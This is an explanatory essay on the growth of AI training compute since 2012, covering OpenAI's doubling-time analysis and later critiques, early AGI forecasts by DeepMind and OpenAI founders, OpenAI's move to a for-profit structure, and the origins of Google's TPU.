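Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and most of their worked examples look that accurate. Their estimate for Google's 2016 translation system is much rougher. The published GPU time comes to about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, but the version Google put into service was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, in one pass instead of ten. That implies 10 to 100 times as much compute, so OpenAI multiplied by 32, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days. The worked examples don't include AlphaGo Zero, the system on which the headline finding depends.

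### Eighteen doublings in five years

The headline figures are consistent. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, which would take 62 months, or a little over five years, at 3.4 months each. That roughly matches the time between AlexNet's contest win in autumn 2012 and DeepMind's publication of AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Because the growth was so large, errors in the estimates have a limited effect on the doubling time. If the figure for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high, the increase would be 100,000-fold and the doubling time 3.7 months.

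OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and later as 3.4. The original text, preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), gives 3.43 months for the line of best fit. Amodei and Hernandez compared this with Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, which they took to mean a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, compute would have grown only 12-fold.

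Most of the difference came from using more chips. Amodei and Hernandez divided the history into four eras. Before 2012, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs and took 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were also faster, and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Adding more GPUs brought little benefit because researchers did not yet know how to divide the work well among so many. In 2016 and 2017, they found ways around this, such as processing much larger batches of examples at once, and Google began to use chips of its own design.

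Google's neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs to find a good one, used about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet. It used 400 times as many chips for about five times as long, and each chip was about 2.7 times as fast, so faster chips contributed least to the increase.

That example also fits OpenAI's definition poorly, because the search spread its 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days across 12,800 separate networks. AlphaGo Zero is a poor fit too, because most of its compute went into self-play. The chart is therefore a poor record of how large networks had become.

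In 2019, OpenAI extended the analysis back to the perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1959. From then until 2012, compute doubled roughly every two years. At that rate, a 300,000-fold increase takes about 36 years. Periods of enthusiasm and disappointment about AI had little visible effect on the trend. These older estimates are less certain, and OpenAI aimed only to get them right to the nearest factor of ten.

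### What Amodei and Hernandez concluded

Given the past trend, the work on specialised chips and the money at stake, Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", which is a weaker claim than a forecast that it would. They expected cost and physics to stop the trend eventually, but saw room for several more years of growth. The hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, by their estimate, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also already owned many more chips for running finished networks than for training new ones, and could use some of them for training.

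"AI and Compute" said that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but that using a huge amount sometimes only exposes the faults of current algorithms. Its own data don't support the claim of predictable improvement, because they show how much compute went into each system but not how well any system performed. The evidence had to come from elsewhere, such as the error curves Baidu published in December 2017.

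The analysis also listed important recent work that needed little compute. The Adam training method took less than 0.0007 petaflop/s-days. The transformer took 0.089, about as much as Sutskever's translation model three years earlier. The largest training runs of 2017 were for Go, and AlphaGo Zero used roughly 20,000 times as much compute as the transformer, but the transformer mattered more to the future of AI.

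Amodei and Hernandez concluded from their analysis that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start addressing AI safety and malicious use immediately. Their conclusion depends only on that chance, so it would hold even if the trend soon ended.

### Ryan Carey on when the money would run out

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford such growth. The calculation has four steps:

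1. The compute in the largest experiments grows tenfold about every year.
2. The price of a given amount of compute falls tenfold only every 4 to 12 years.
3. The cost of the largest experiment therefore rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
4. AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, so a $20 billion experiment is 3.5 to 4.5 years away and a $200 billion one 5 to 6 years away.

Twenty billion dollars was about what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. Two hundred billion was 1% of the American economy, a share similar to the Manhattan Project's. Carey's outer limit of about ten years allowed for new kinds of chip making compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, which could extend the trend by another three or four years. The third step contains a small algebra error. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings the limits forward by three to six months,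 but the argument still holds.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had made a stronger prediction than the post. He told a committee of the House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the growth in training compute "to continue for the next 5 years" using only proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction because he expected private companies to have stopped keeping up with the growth by then.

Carey also asked what the trend might reach before it stopped. One milestone was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for the first 18 years of life. An AI with that much compute, similar data and an equally efficient way of learning should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can. The median estimate was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would pass within 3.5 years. But the estimates ran from 200 petaflop/s-days to 70 trillion, and AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, had already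 passed the lowest. A range that wide makes the milestone of little use for predicting dates. The comparison also assumes that AI can learn as efficiently as a human, and many sceptics thought achieving that was the hardest problem.

Carey also suggested a rougher test. The trend could last about six more years, roughly the time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Anyone who thinks general intelligence is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect general intelligence to take longer than those six years.

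### Ben Garfinkel's opposite reading

Many readers took OpenAI's chart as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post revised in February 2019, argued that the same data could just as easily support the opposite view. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, so if compute had grown much faster than they thought, each increase had produced less improvement than they thought. And if the growth could not last, as Carey had argued, progress should soon slow.

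OpenAI's own comparison shows how large the correction could be. An observer might have believed that compute had grown 12-fold in five years, or 3.6 doublings, and credited all the progress to that growth. On learning that compute had doubled 18 times, the observer should conclude that each doubling contributed only a fifth as much progress as they had thought.

Garfinkel considered this the natural reading. When spending on drug research rises quickly and the number of new drugs does not, people worry about the future of drug research. Treating AI differently requires a reason, and one possibility is a threshold, such as the compute of a human brain, beyond which machines quickly become able to do most human work. Faster growth in compute would then mean reaching that threshold sooner. But Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing, and pointed out that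 the chart covered only the best-funded projects.

The argument is sound for someone who had no other evidence about what more compute could achieve. It is weaker for progress in images or speech, because the record-setting systems there used far less compute than AlphaGo Zero. Deep Speech 2 used only about 50 times as much as AlexNet. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who had measured the returns directly, as Baidu's team had for data. Their curves already showed steeply diminishing returns, and learning how fast the world's largest experiments were growing would not have changed those curves.

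### More systems and a slower trend

The record for training compute stopped growing at this pace almost as soon as OpenAI had described it, and Brockman's forecast failed. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A 3.4-month doubling time would have produced a more than 500-fold increase by then. Carey had allowed for an early end to the trend, but the reason Carey analysed can't explain it, because GPT-3 cost far less than $20 billion.

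In the fullest later analysis, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated training compute for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Amodei and Hernandez had originally used 15 systems.

| Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 1952–2010 | 21 months |
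| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems only | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |

The slower figures do not mean that OpenAI miscalculated. When Sevilla's team limited their data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 6.2. For the period from AlphaZero to early 2022, they got 4.5 months. The doubling time for the whole decade is longer than either because the second period starts lower than the first one ends. The fitted line for the first period reaches about 10²¹ operations at the end of 2017, pulled up by DeepMind's game-playing systems, and the line for the following years begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹.

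Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain this with two trends. Training compute for most systems kept doubling every five or six months. From late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, a few companies with large budgets also trained systems that used far more compute, and compute for these grew more slowly. OpenAI's trend line began among the ordinary systems and ended among the large ones, so it was steeper than either trend. The explanation fits well, but the team chose the large systems partly by intuition, had only 16 of them for the main estimate, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

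The AlphaGo systems raise the growth rate in OpenAI's data. AlphaGo Master, of January 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier system. Without the Go programs, the best comparison for AlexNet is probably Xception, a single image network that Google trained in 2016 with 5 petaflop/s-days. Xception used 860 times as much compute as AlexNet had about four years earlier, which is a doubling every five months. That is still very fast, but closer to the later estimates than to OpenAI's 3.4 months.

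Several of the 2022 paper's researchers later founded Epoch AI, which keeps the estimates up to date. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. If OpenAI's trend had continued, compute would have grown more than 11 times a year. The cost of training has risen more slowly than compute, at 3.5 times a year, because chips' performance per dollar has improved. It has grown by 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold in about six years, well within the range Carey assumed.

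Because growth was slower, the limit Carey described is further away, but it still exists. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected Anthropic and OpenAI to be able to grow quickly for a few more years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, it wrote, continued scaling "would require an economic transformation". Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). That spending covers running models and experiments as well as training, so it can't be compared directly with Carey's $20 billion for one experiment.

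### Compute and better methods

OpenAI's post measured compute, one of the three things it named as driving progress. OpenAI later estimated improvements in algorithms in *AI and Efficiency*. When Arden Koehler interviewed Hernandez about both in 2020, they compared a 300,000-fold increase in compute with a 25-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency at the same tasks, which is 18 doublings against fewer than five. On those figures, there was good reason to look at compute first when explaining the most impressive systems of the 2010s.

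The balance may since have changed. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

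In OpenAI's unit, 10²⁶ operations is about 1.2 million petaflop/s-days, or 620 times the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero. The 2018 trend would have passed that level in mid-2020. Carey's median figure for simulating a human childhood is more than five times 10²⁶ operations.

The statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a forum thread, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the same thread. Anthropic has an interest in looking more efficient than its competitors, but Kaplan has access to the real numbers, and outsiders have to guess. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks that some of them took less than 10²⁶. In 2018, researchers published enough detail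 for OpenAI to check its estimates, often with the people who had trained the systems. Laboratories now mostly keep such details secret.

Epoch AI disagrees and describes progress as "dominated by scale". Part of the disagreement is about periods, since Epoch AI is describing the whole time since 2020. The rest is harder to settle, because the value of a new method often depends on how much compute is available. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives figures for the change from LSTMs to transformers, based on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. With about 10¹⁵ operations, a transformer does as well as an LSTM with 6 times the compute. With 10¹⁷, the advantage is 28 times, and at the scale Google used in 2017 it would be about 91 times. Neither the invention nor the larger computers would have produced that last figure alone, so it makes little sense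 to divide the credit between them.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this matters less for a company that measures its progress every few months, because its compute changes little between measurements. If Anthropic's estimates come from comparisons over similarly short periods, most of the gain Kaplan described is due to better methods.

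"Algorithmic" progress can also include much work on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better text had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Data quality was on Amodei's own list of ingredients, so this gain hardly counts against that memo. The tests were fairly easy, though, and the largest models were trained with a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ operations, so the proportions may be different at the frontier.

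Better methods also cost compute to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

With the same researchers and ten times the compute for experiments, progress would be 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but more compute for experiments would speed up progress at any laboratory that has to test its ideas. OpenAI's measure counted only the compute used to train the final system, so it left out these experiments. A company can therefore depend heavily on compute even if its individual training runs grow slowly. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

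It is hard to judge a model's abilities from its training compute because the compute needed for a given result keeps changing. If better methods cut that amount to a third each year, 10²⁶ operations today achieve the same result as 2.7 × 10²⁷ did three years ago. Compute remains a fair guide when a laboratory trains a small and a large model in the same way in the same month. Comparisons between years or companies can be off by more than a factor of ten.

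The kind of training also matters. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of these differences. It also uses compute, so the differences show the limits of pre-training loss as a measure more clearly than the limits of total compute.

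Governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate, partly because it is easy to count, the reason OpenAI gave in 2018. Sam McCandlish, another founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the scaling laws paper, now argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. A lower threshold would cover more models now, but it will also go out of date if methods keep improving.

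## Forecasts of general AI by the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI

Before OpenAI published "AI and Compute" in 2018, its founders were already using expected growth in computing power to argue about when AGI might arrive. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had predicted a date years earlier. Most of their dates fall between 2023 and 2028, but their reasons differ, including the role compute plays in them.

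### Shane Legg's date for human-level AI

In December 2009, Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience institute at University College London. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), an annual review of predictions on his personal blog, he wrote that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but the mean of his probability distribution was 2028 because he also thought the 2030s fairly likely. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The archived post has no date, but Al Fin (2009) discussed it in December 2009 in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*.

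Legg began by extending a graph of the world's fastest computers over the previous 50 years, and predicted about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The first prediction was close. The fastest machine of 2020 reached 0.44 × 10¹⁸, and another passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. The second looks out of reach on the same test, which uses high-precision arithmetic. But a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's 2022 chips already has a top speed of about 10²⁰ at the lower precision that is enough for training neural networks.

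Legg did not derive the date from the graph. He concluded that "computer power is unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He expected more compute to help with that search and to let a less efficient algorithm succeed.

Legg looked to the brain for the algorithms. He thought neuroscientists already understood a good deal about how it learns from rewards, but that the cortex would be much harder to understand. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models (models that learn to produce data like their training data) powerful enough to fill the cortex's role in an AGI. GPT-2 and GPT-3 arrived roughly on that schedule and loosely fit the description, although the transformer was not among the methods he listed and did not come from neuroscience. Because Legg's forecast depended on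 new algorithms, it fell some way short of claiming that scale alone would be enough for general AI. The later views of his co-founder Demis Hassabis also depended on new algorithms.

In the comments, Carl Shulman objected to the 90% range. He wrote that other people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience disagreed with Legg, so to justify such confidence Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends all at once, and that the ones he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted that this was probably a biased sample.

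### A date that stayed the same

Legg later described the forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, and at the end of 2011 he left it unchanged. The mode and mean are enough to work out the rest of the curve. If it starts at the beginning of 2010, the mode is 15 years away and the mean 18. For a log-normal distribution with spread σ,

mean / mode = e^(1.5σ²) and median = mode × e^(σ²)

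The first formula gives a σ of about 0.35, and the second puts the median 16.9 years after the start, at the end of 2026. The narrowest range containing 90% of the probability runs from 2018 to 2037. This nearly matches Legg's range, so the assumed starting point seems about right.

This curve gives AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving after 2050. Yet in a 2011 interview, Legg gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050. The two forecasts have similar midpoints but differ in how much uncertainty they include.

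At the end of 2011, he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, separate systems could do most of these things. DeepMind's Gato combined several of them in 2022, though not hearing.

Legg has repeated the 2028 date ever since. He told TIME that he first made the prediction more than two decades ago. In Patel's 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he put more weight on scale, saying that exponential growth in compute and data had made it likely that researchers would find algorithms able to use them. In December 2025, according to Frontier Voices, he said that "minimal AGI", the lowest of his three levels, was probably about two years away, with a range of one to five.

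Frontier Voices treats this as sixteen years of consistency, but a forecaster who keeps the same date as years pass without AGI has changed his mind. On the 2009 curve, the median moves to late 2030 if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025. Legg's "about two" years was therefore more optimistic than his original forecast, unless minimal AGI is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2009.

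### From missing ideas to missing hardware at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders wrote about AGI mostly in emails. These became public because of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest early donor, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI (2024) published some of the emails in its defence, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others from the court record.

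In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. Compute was not part of this original case for OpenAI. Altman proposed starting with seven to ten people and gave no date for AGI.

In February 2016, Musk wrote that connecting many deep networks sounded like at least a key part of the answer. He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, given its resources. Sutskever, then at OpenAI, disagreed that the problem was so simple. He wrote that "we lack key ideas", that computers might also be too slow, and that large clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less than talented people. This is consistent with his 2014 guarantee of success, which covered tasks with labelled examples, not general intelligence.

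By June 2017, Sutskever had shifted his emphasis to large experiments, and he told Musk that 95% of progress came from running them quickly. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of GPUs in a single experiment, so a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times as large as before. OpenAI's Dota experiments already used more than a thousand processor cores each, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

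A month later, on 12 July, he sent Musk and Greg Brockman an argument that led to a date:

1. Neural networks, among the oldest and simplest ideas in AI, were right all along and only needed modern hardware.
2. Breakthroughs come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments. The speed of hardware therefore limits what they can discover.
3. Deep learning hardware will become ten times faster every year for four or five years.
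4. In as little as four years, a single overnight experiment will use enough compute to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm.
5. Finding that algorithm will take another two to four years of experiments in simulations where many agents compete.

The steps add up to AGI between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest. That date is based on compute, but Sutskever did not think compute was enough. He listed several missing ideas, such as how to use knowledge of one thing to learn another and how to build curious systems. He argued that researchers with enough hardware would find the answers, like physicists with a big enough particle accelerator. The history of deep learning gave this argument some support, but the remaining ideas may be harder to find than the earlier ones.

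The second step roughly fits AlexNet and the translation model, but not OpenAI Five, which trained for ten months. The third step was far too optimistic. Epoch AI's figures for the growth of training compute and its cost imply that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. That is a sixfold improvement in five years, while Sutskever expected as much as 100,000-fold. Companies made up some of the difference by spending much more.

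The fifth step relied on self-play. Sutskever had written in June that competing agents always give each other the right level of challenge, so they can keep improving without limit. The biggest advances after 2018 came from language models instead, which OpenAI's plans that summer did not mention.

His shorter forecasts from June and July 2017 show how reliable his timing was:

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
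|---|---|---|
| Win at one-on-one Dota | July 2017 | August 2017 |
| Solve adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) | August 2017 | Still unsolved |
| Robot hand solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | October 2019, with frequent failures |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Beat every human team at a top university contest in 2025 |
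| AI proves a long-standing conjecture | July 2020 | Several by late 2026 |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not solved |

He was right about the direction of most of these, but his dates were nearly always too early, by between a month and more than five years. The AGI date could easily be too early as well.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left for Tesla, gave compute a larger role than anyone else in the emails did. In January 2018, he wrote to Musk that he strongly suspected compute would be necessary "(and possibly even sufficient)" for AGI. He reasoned that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, that any laboratory could quickly copy a published improvement, and that improvements meant little without scale. This is close to claiming that compute is sufficient for AGI, but Karpathy presented it as a suspicion and gave no date.

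### The public argument in 2018

On the same day as Karpathy's email, Brockman wrote to Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years", or by January 2028. He based the plan on self-play, which he thought Dota and AlphaGo had validated, along with custom chips and a huge data centre. He also acknowledged that a few limitations of deep learning kept systems from learning from as little experience as people need.

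In public, the two men were more cautious. Brockman gave a talk in November 2018 called "Can we rule out near-term AGI?", and Sutskever argued at a conference that month that near-term AGI was a serious possibility. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Since 2012, neural networks had overtaken specialised methods in one field after another, including vision, translation and games.
2. The basic method was old. Much of what had changed was the compute behind it, which had grown 300,000-fold in the largest experiments.
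3. New hardware would allow several more years of rapid growth.
4. Nobody could say with confidence what networks with that much more compute would be unable to do.

From this they concluded that people should prepare for AGI in the near future, without claiming that it would arrive.

The conclusion is hard to dispute because it is so weak. Someone who gives AGI a 2% chance within ten years can accept it, and so can someone who gives it 60%. The argument also relies on uncertainty about limits, which can't show that the limits are far away. The third step soon became harder to defend, since the record for training compute rose little between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. But language models gained new abilities during that slower period, which gave the fourth step some support.

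### How compute became a reason for a for-profit company

Musk doubted that OpenAI should be a non-profit before anyone there was asking for billions of dollars. In November 2015, he thought the proposed structure would give staff mixed incentives. A year later, he told colleagues at another company that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

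In the July 2017 email, Sutskever asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He said spending would then have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. The next day, Brockman reported that he, Sutskever and Musk agreed a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. Within ten days he was proposing a company for AI research and hardware, starting in 2018.

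OpenAI now says it realised in "early 2017" that it would need billions of dollars. The first email it quotes with such a figure is from July, so it may have realised this a little later than it says.

The founders also considered merging with Cerebras, a start-up designing an unusually large AI chip. Brockman wrote that exclusive access to its hardware would give OpenAI an "overwhelming hardware advantage over Google", according to Glitchwire's report from the trial. In August, Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, noted that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they expected the data centre alone to cost that much.

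Talks about the new company collapsed in September over who would control it. OpenAI then tried to raise more as a non-profit. Brockman wrote in his November journal, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), that it needed no more than $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not speed up the work at that point. The $10 billion was a longer-term target. Musk told Brockman that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw it.

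Musk's doubts were reasonable. OpenAI took in about $33 million in 2017, mostly from donations, and at that rate it would have needed 300 years to collect $10 billion. Musk left the board in February 2018 after failing to persuade the others to join Tesla. That December, he told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

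In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Altman's draft of the announcement said that growing investment in compute across the field had forced OpenAI to expand faster than planned, and that it had not been able to raise enough as a non-profit. Fortune (2024) reported that the non-profit had raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from others.

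At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Another witness, named Campbell, agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, which it could also pursue through safety research or policy. The need for computing power therefore justifies a for-profit structure only if OpenAI had to build AGI itself.

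### Whether the founders believed their forecasts

Founders have good reasons to make AGI sound close. They need investors, and they compete for researchers with companies that pay more. Recruitment influenced what OpenAI said in public. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the whole point of its launch announcement was to attract top talent, and Sutskever defended publishing all of its research partly because it helped with hiring.

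The private emails usually cited to show that the founders believed their public forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because many were also requests for money. Sutskever sent his forecast to OpenAI's largest donor, in an email that went on to discuss funding. Brockman's remark about ten years appears under the heading "Fundraising" and describes what he and Sutskever could convince other people of.

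Documents written for other readers are better evidence. In April 2018, after talking to Altman, Zilis reported that the Dota bot's rapid improvement had made people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Brockman treated the need for billions of dollars as a real problem in his journal, although the published entries give no date for AGI. In one entry, he questioned Musk's sincerity, asking why someone who really believed AGI would change everything would not put in his own money.

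In September 2017, Brockman also wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Fortune (2026). That month, he and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of financial returns had influenced their decisions. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Glitchwire reports that he and Altman had also invested in Cerebras in 2017 without telling Musk.

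None of this shows that they doubted their own forecasts. A person who expects AGI to need vast amounts of compute has good reason to buy shares in a chip company. But financial interest can also make a person less critical of a sincere belief, and emails can't rule that out. Each side also published a selection of documents that helped its case. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was about promises to a charity, not whether the forecasts were sincere.

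The objection is weaker against Legg's original forecast, which he published before DeepMind existed. He wrote at the time that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers for fear of seeming like cranks. Talking about AGI did become useful to him later. He told TIME that he would bring up how soon AGI might arrive to see how people reacted, because he valued comfort with such ideas.

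### The dates at the end of 2026

| Forecast | Date for AGI | Main reason | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | Progress in neuroscience and learning algorithms | Soon plentiful, and a help in finding algorithms |
| Musk, 2016 | Over 10% chance for DeepMind by 2018 or 2019 | DeepMind's resources | Not mentioned separately |
| Sutskever, 2017 | 2023 to 2025 at the earliest | Faster hardware, then self-play | Sets the earliest date |
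| Brockman, 2018 | By January 2028 | Self-play, after Dota and AlphaGo | One of the main things to build |

Musk's period ended without AGI, as one would expect from a chance of little more than 10%. Sutskever's earliest dates have also passed. This does not refute him, because he wrote only of a real chance, but he has since moved his estimate to between about 2030 and 2045. Brockman's ten-year period has just over a year left. The year Legg considered most likely has passed, but his mean and most of the 2030s are still to come.

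Whether any of these forecasts proves right depends partly on what counts as AGI. Legg meant roughly human-level ability. The draft charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 instead defined it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable creative work. Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny that AGI had arrived even after it had, but people who think it has not arrived could equally accuse optimists of lowering the standard.

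The cost estimate is easier to check. Brockman testified that OpenAI's spending on computing had risen from roughly $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The 2026 figure alone is five times Sutskever's upper limit for the cost of AGI, though much of it pays for running models for customers. If AGI arrives by 2028, Brockman's date will have been right, but the hardware will probably have cost far more than the founders expected.

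## Companies that built chips for deep learning

The hardware that OpenAI's founders wanted in 2017 depended on money that chip makers had already spent. A chip takes years to design and may not sell, so an investment in one is harder to fake than a forecast in an email to a donor. But it is harder to tell what the investor believed, because a company that expects a billion people to talk to their phones has as good a reason to build chips for neural networks as one that expects larger networks to lead to AGI.

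### Why graphics and matrix chips suit neural networks

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and running it on one example takes a million multiplications. None of these depends on the result of another, so a chip can do many at once. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few cores that each work through a program quickly. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units because it was designed to compute the colours of millions of separate pixels for games, and the same units can do a layer's multiplications.

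The weights of a layer form a matrix (a table of numbers), and so do the examples in a batch. Most of the layer's computation is multiplying these two matrices, so a chip that does little else can leave out much of what adds to a CPU's size and power use. Memory is usually the chip's main limit because fetching a weight takes more time and energy than multiplying by it. The chip therefore works best when it uses each weight on many examples before fetching the next.

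Training and running a network make different demands on a chip. Training needs fairly precise numbers because each step changes the weights only slightly, but a one-second delay in a batch doesn't matter. Running a trained network, which engineers call inference, can often use eight-bit integers, but it has to be fast because a user is waiting for the answer. A company also trains a network only occasionally but runs it every time someone uses the product.

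### Google's first chip only ran trained networks

Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). They repeatedly decided against using them because the few programs that would benefit ran almost for free on spare computers. They changed their minds in 2013, after a projection showed that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised the speech. The Register's *Revealed* (2017) put the cost of doubling at perhaps $15 billion, assuming 15 large sites at about $1 billion each.

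A rough calculation shows why running the network was the problem. Suppose it has 50 million weights and processes 100 slices of sound a second. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so three minutes of speech needs

180 seconds × 100 slices × 50 million weights × 2 = 1.8 × 10¹² operations

For 500 million people, that is about 10 petaflop/s-days a day. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 took about 0.3 petaflop/s-days to train, by OpenAI's higher estimate.

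Google therefore designed a chip for inference, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and bought ordinary GPUs for training. The goal was ten times the performance of a GPU for the same cost. The team took 15 months to design the chip, build it and install it in data centres, where it started work in 2015. At its centre is a grid of 256 × 256 units, each of which multiplies two eight-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. The weights stay in the grid while the data flows through it. At 700 million cycles a second, the top speed is

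65,536 units × 2 operations × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

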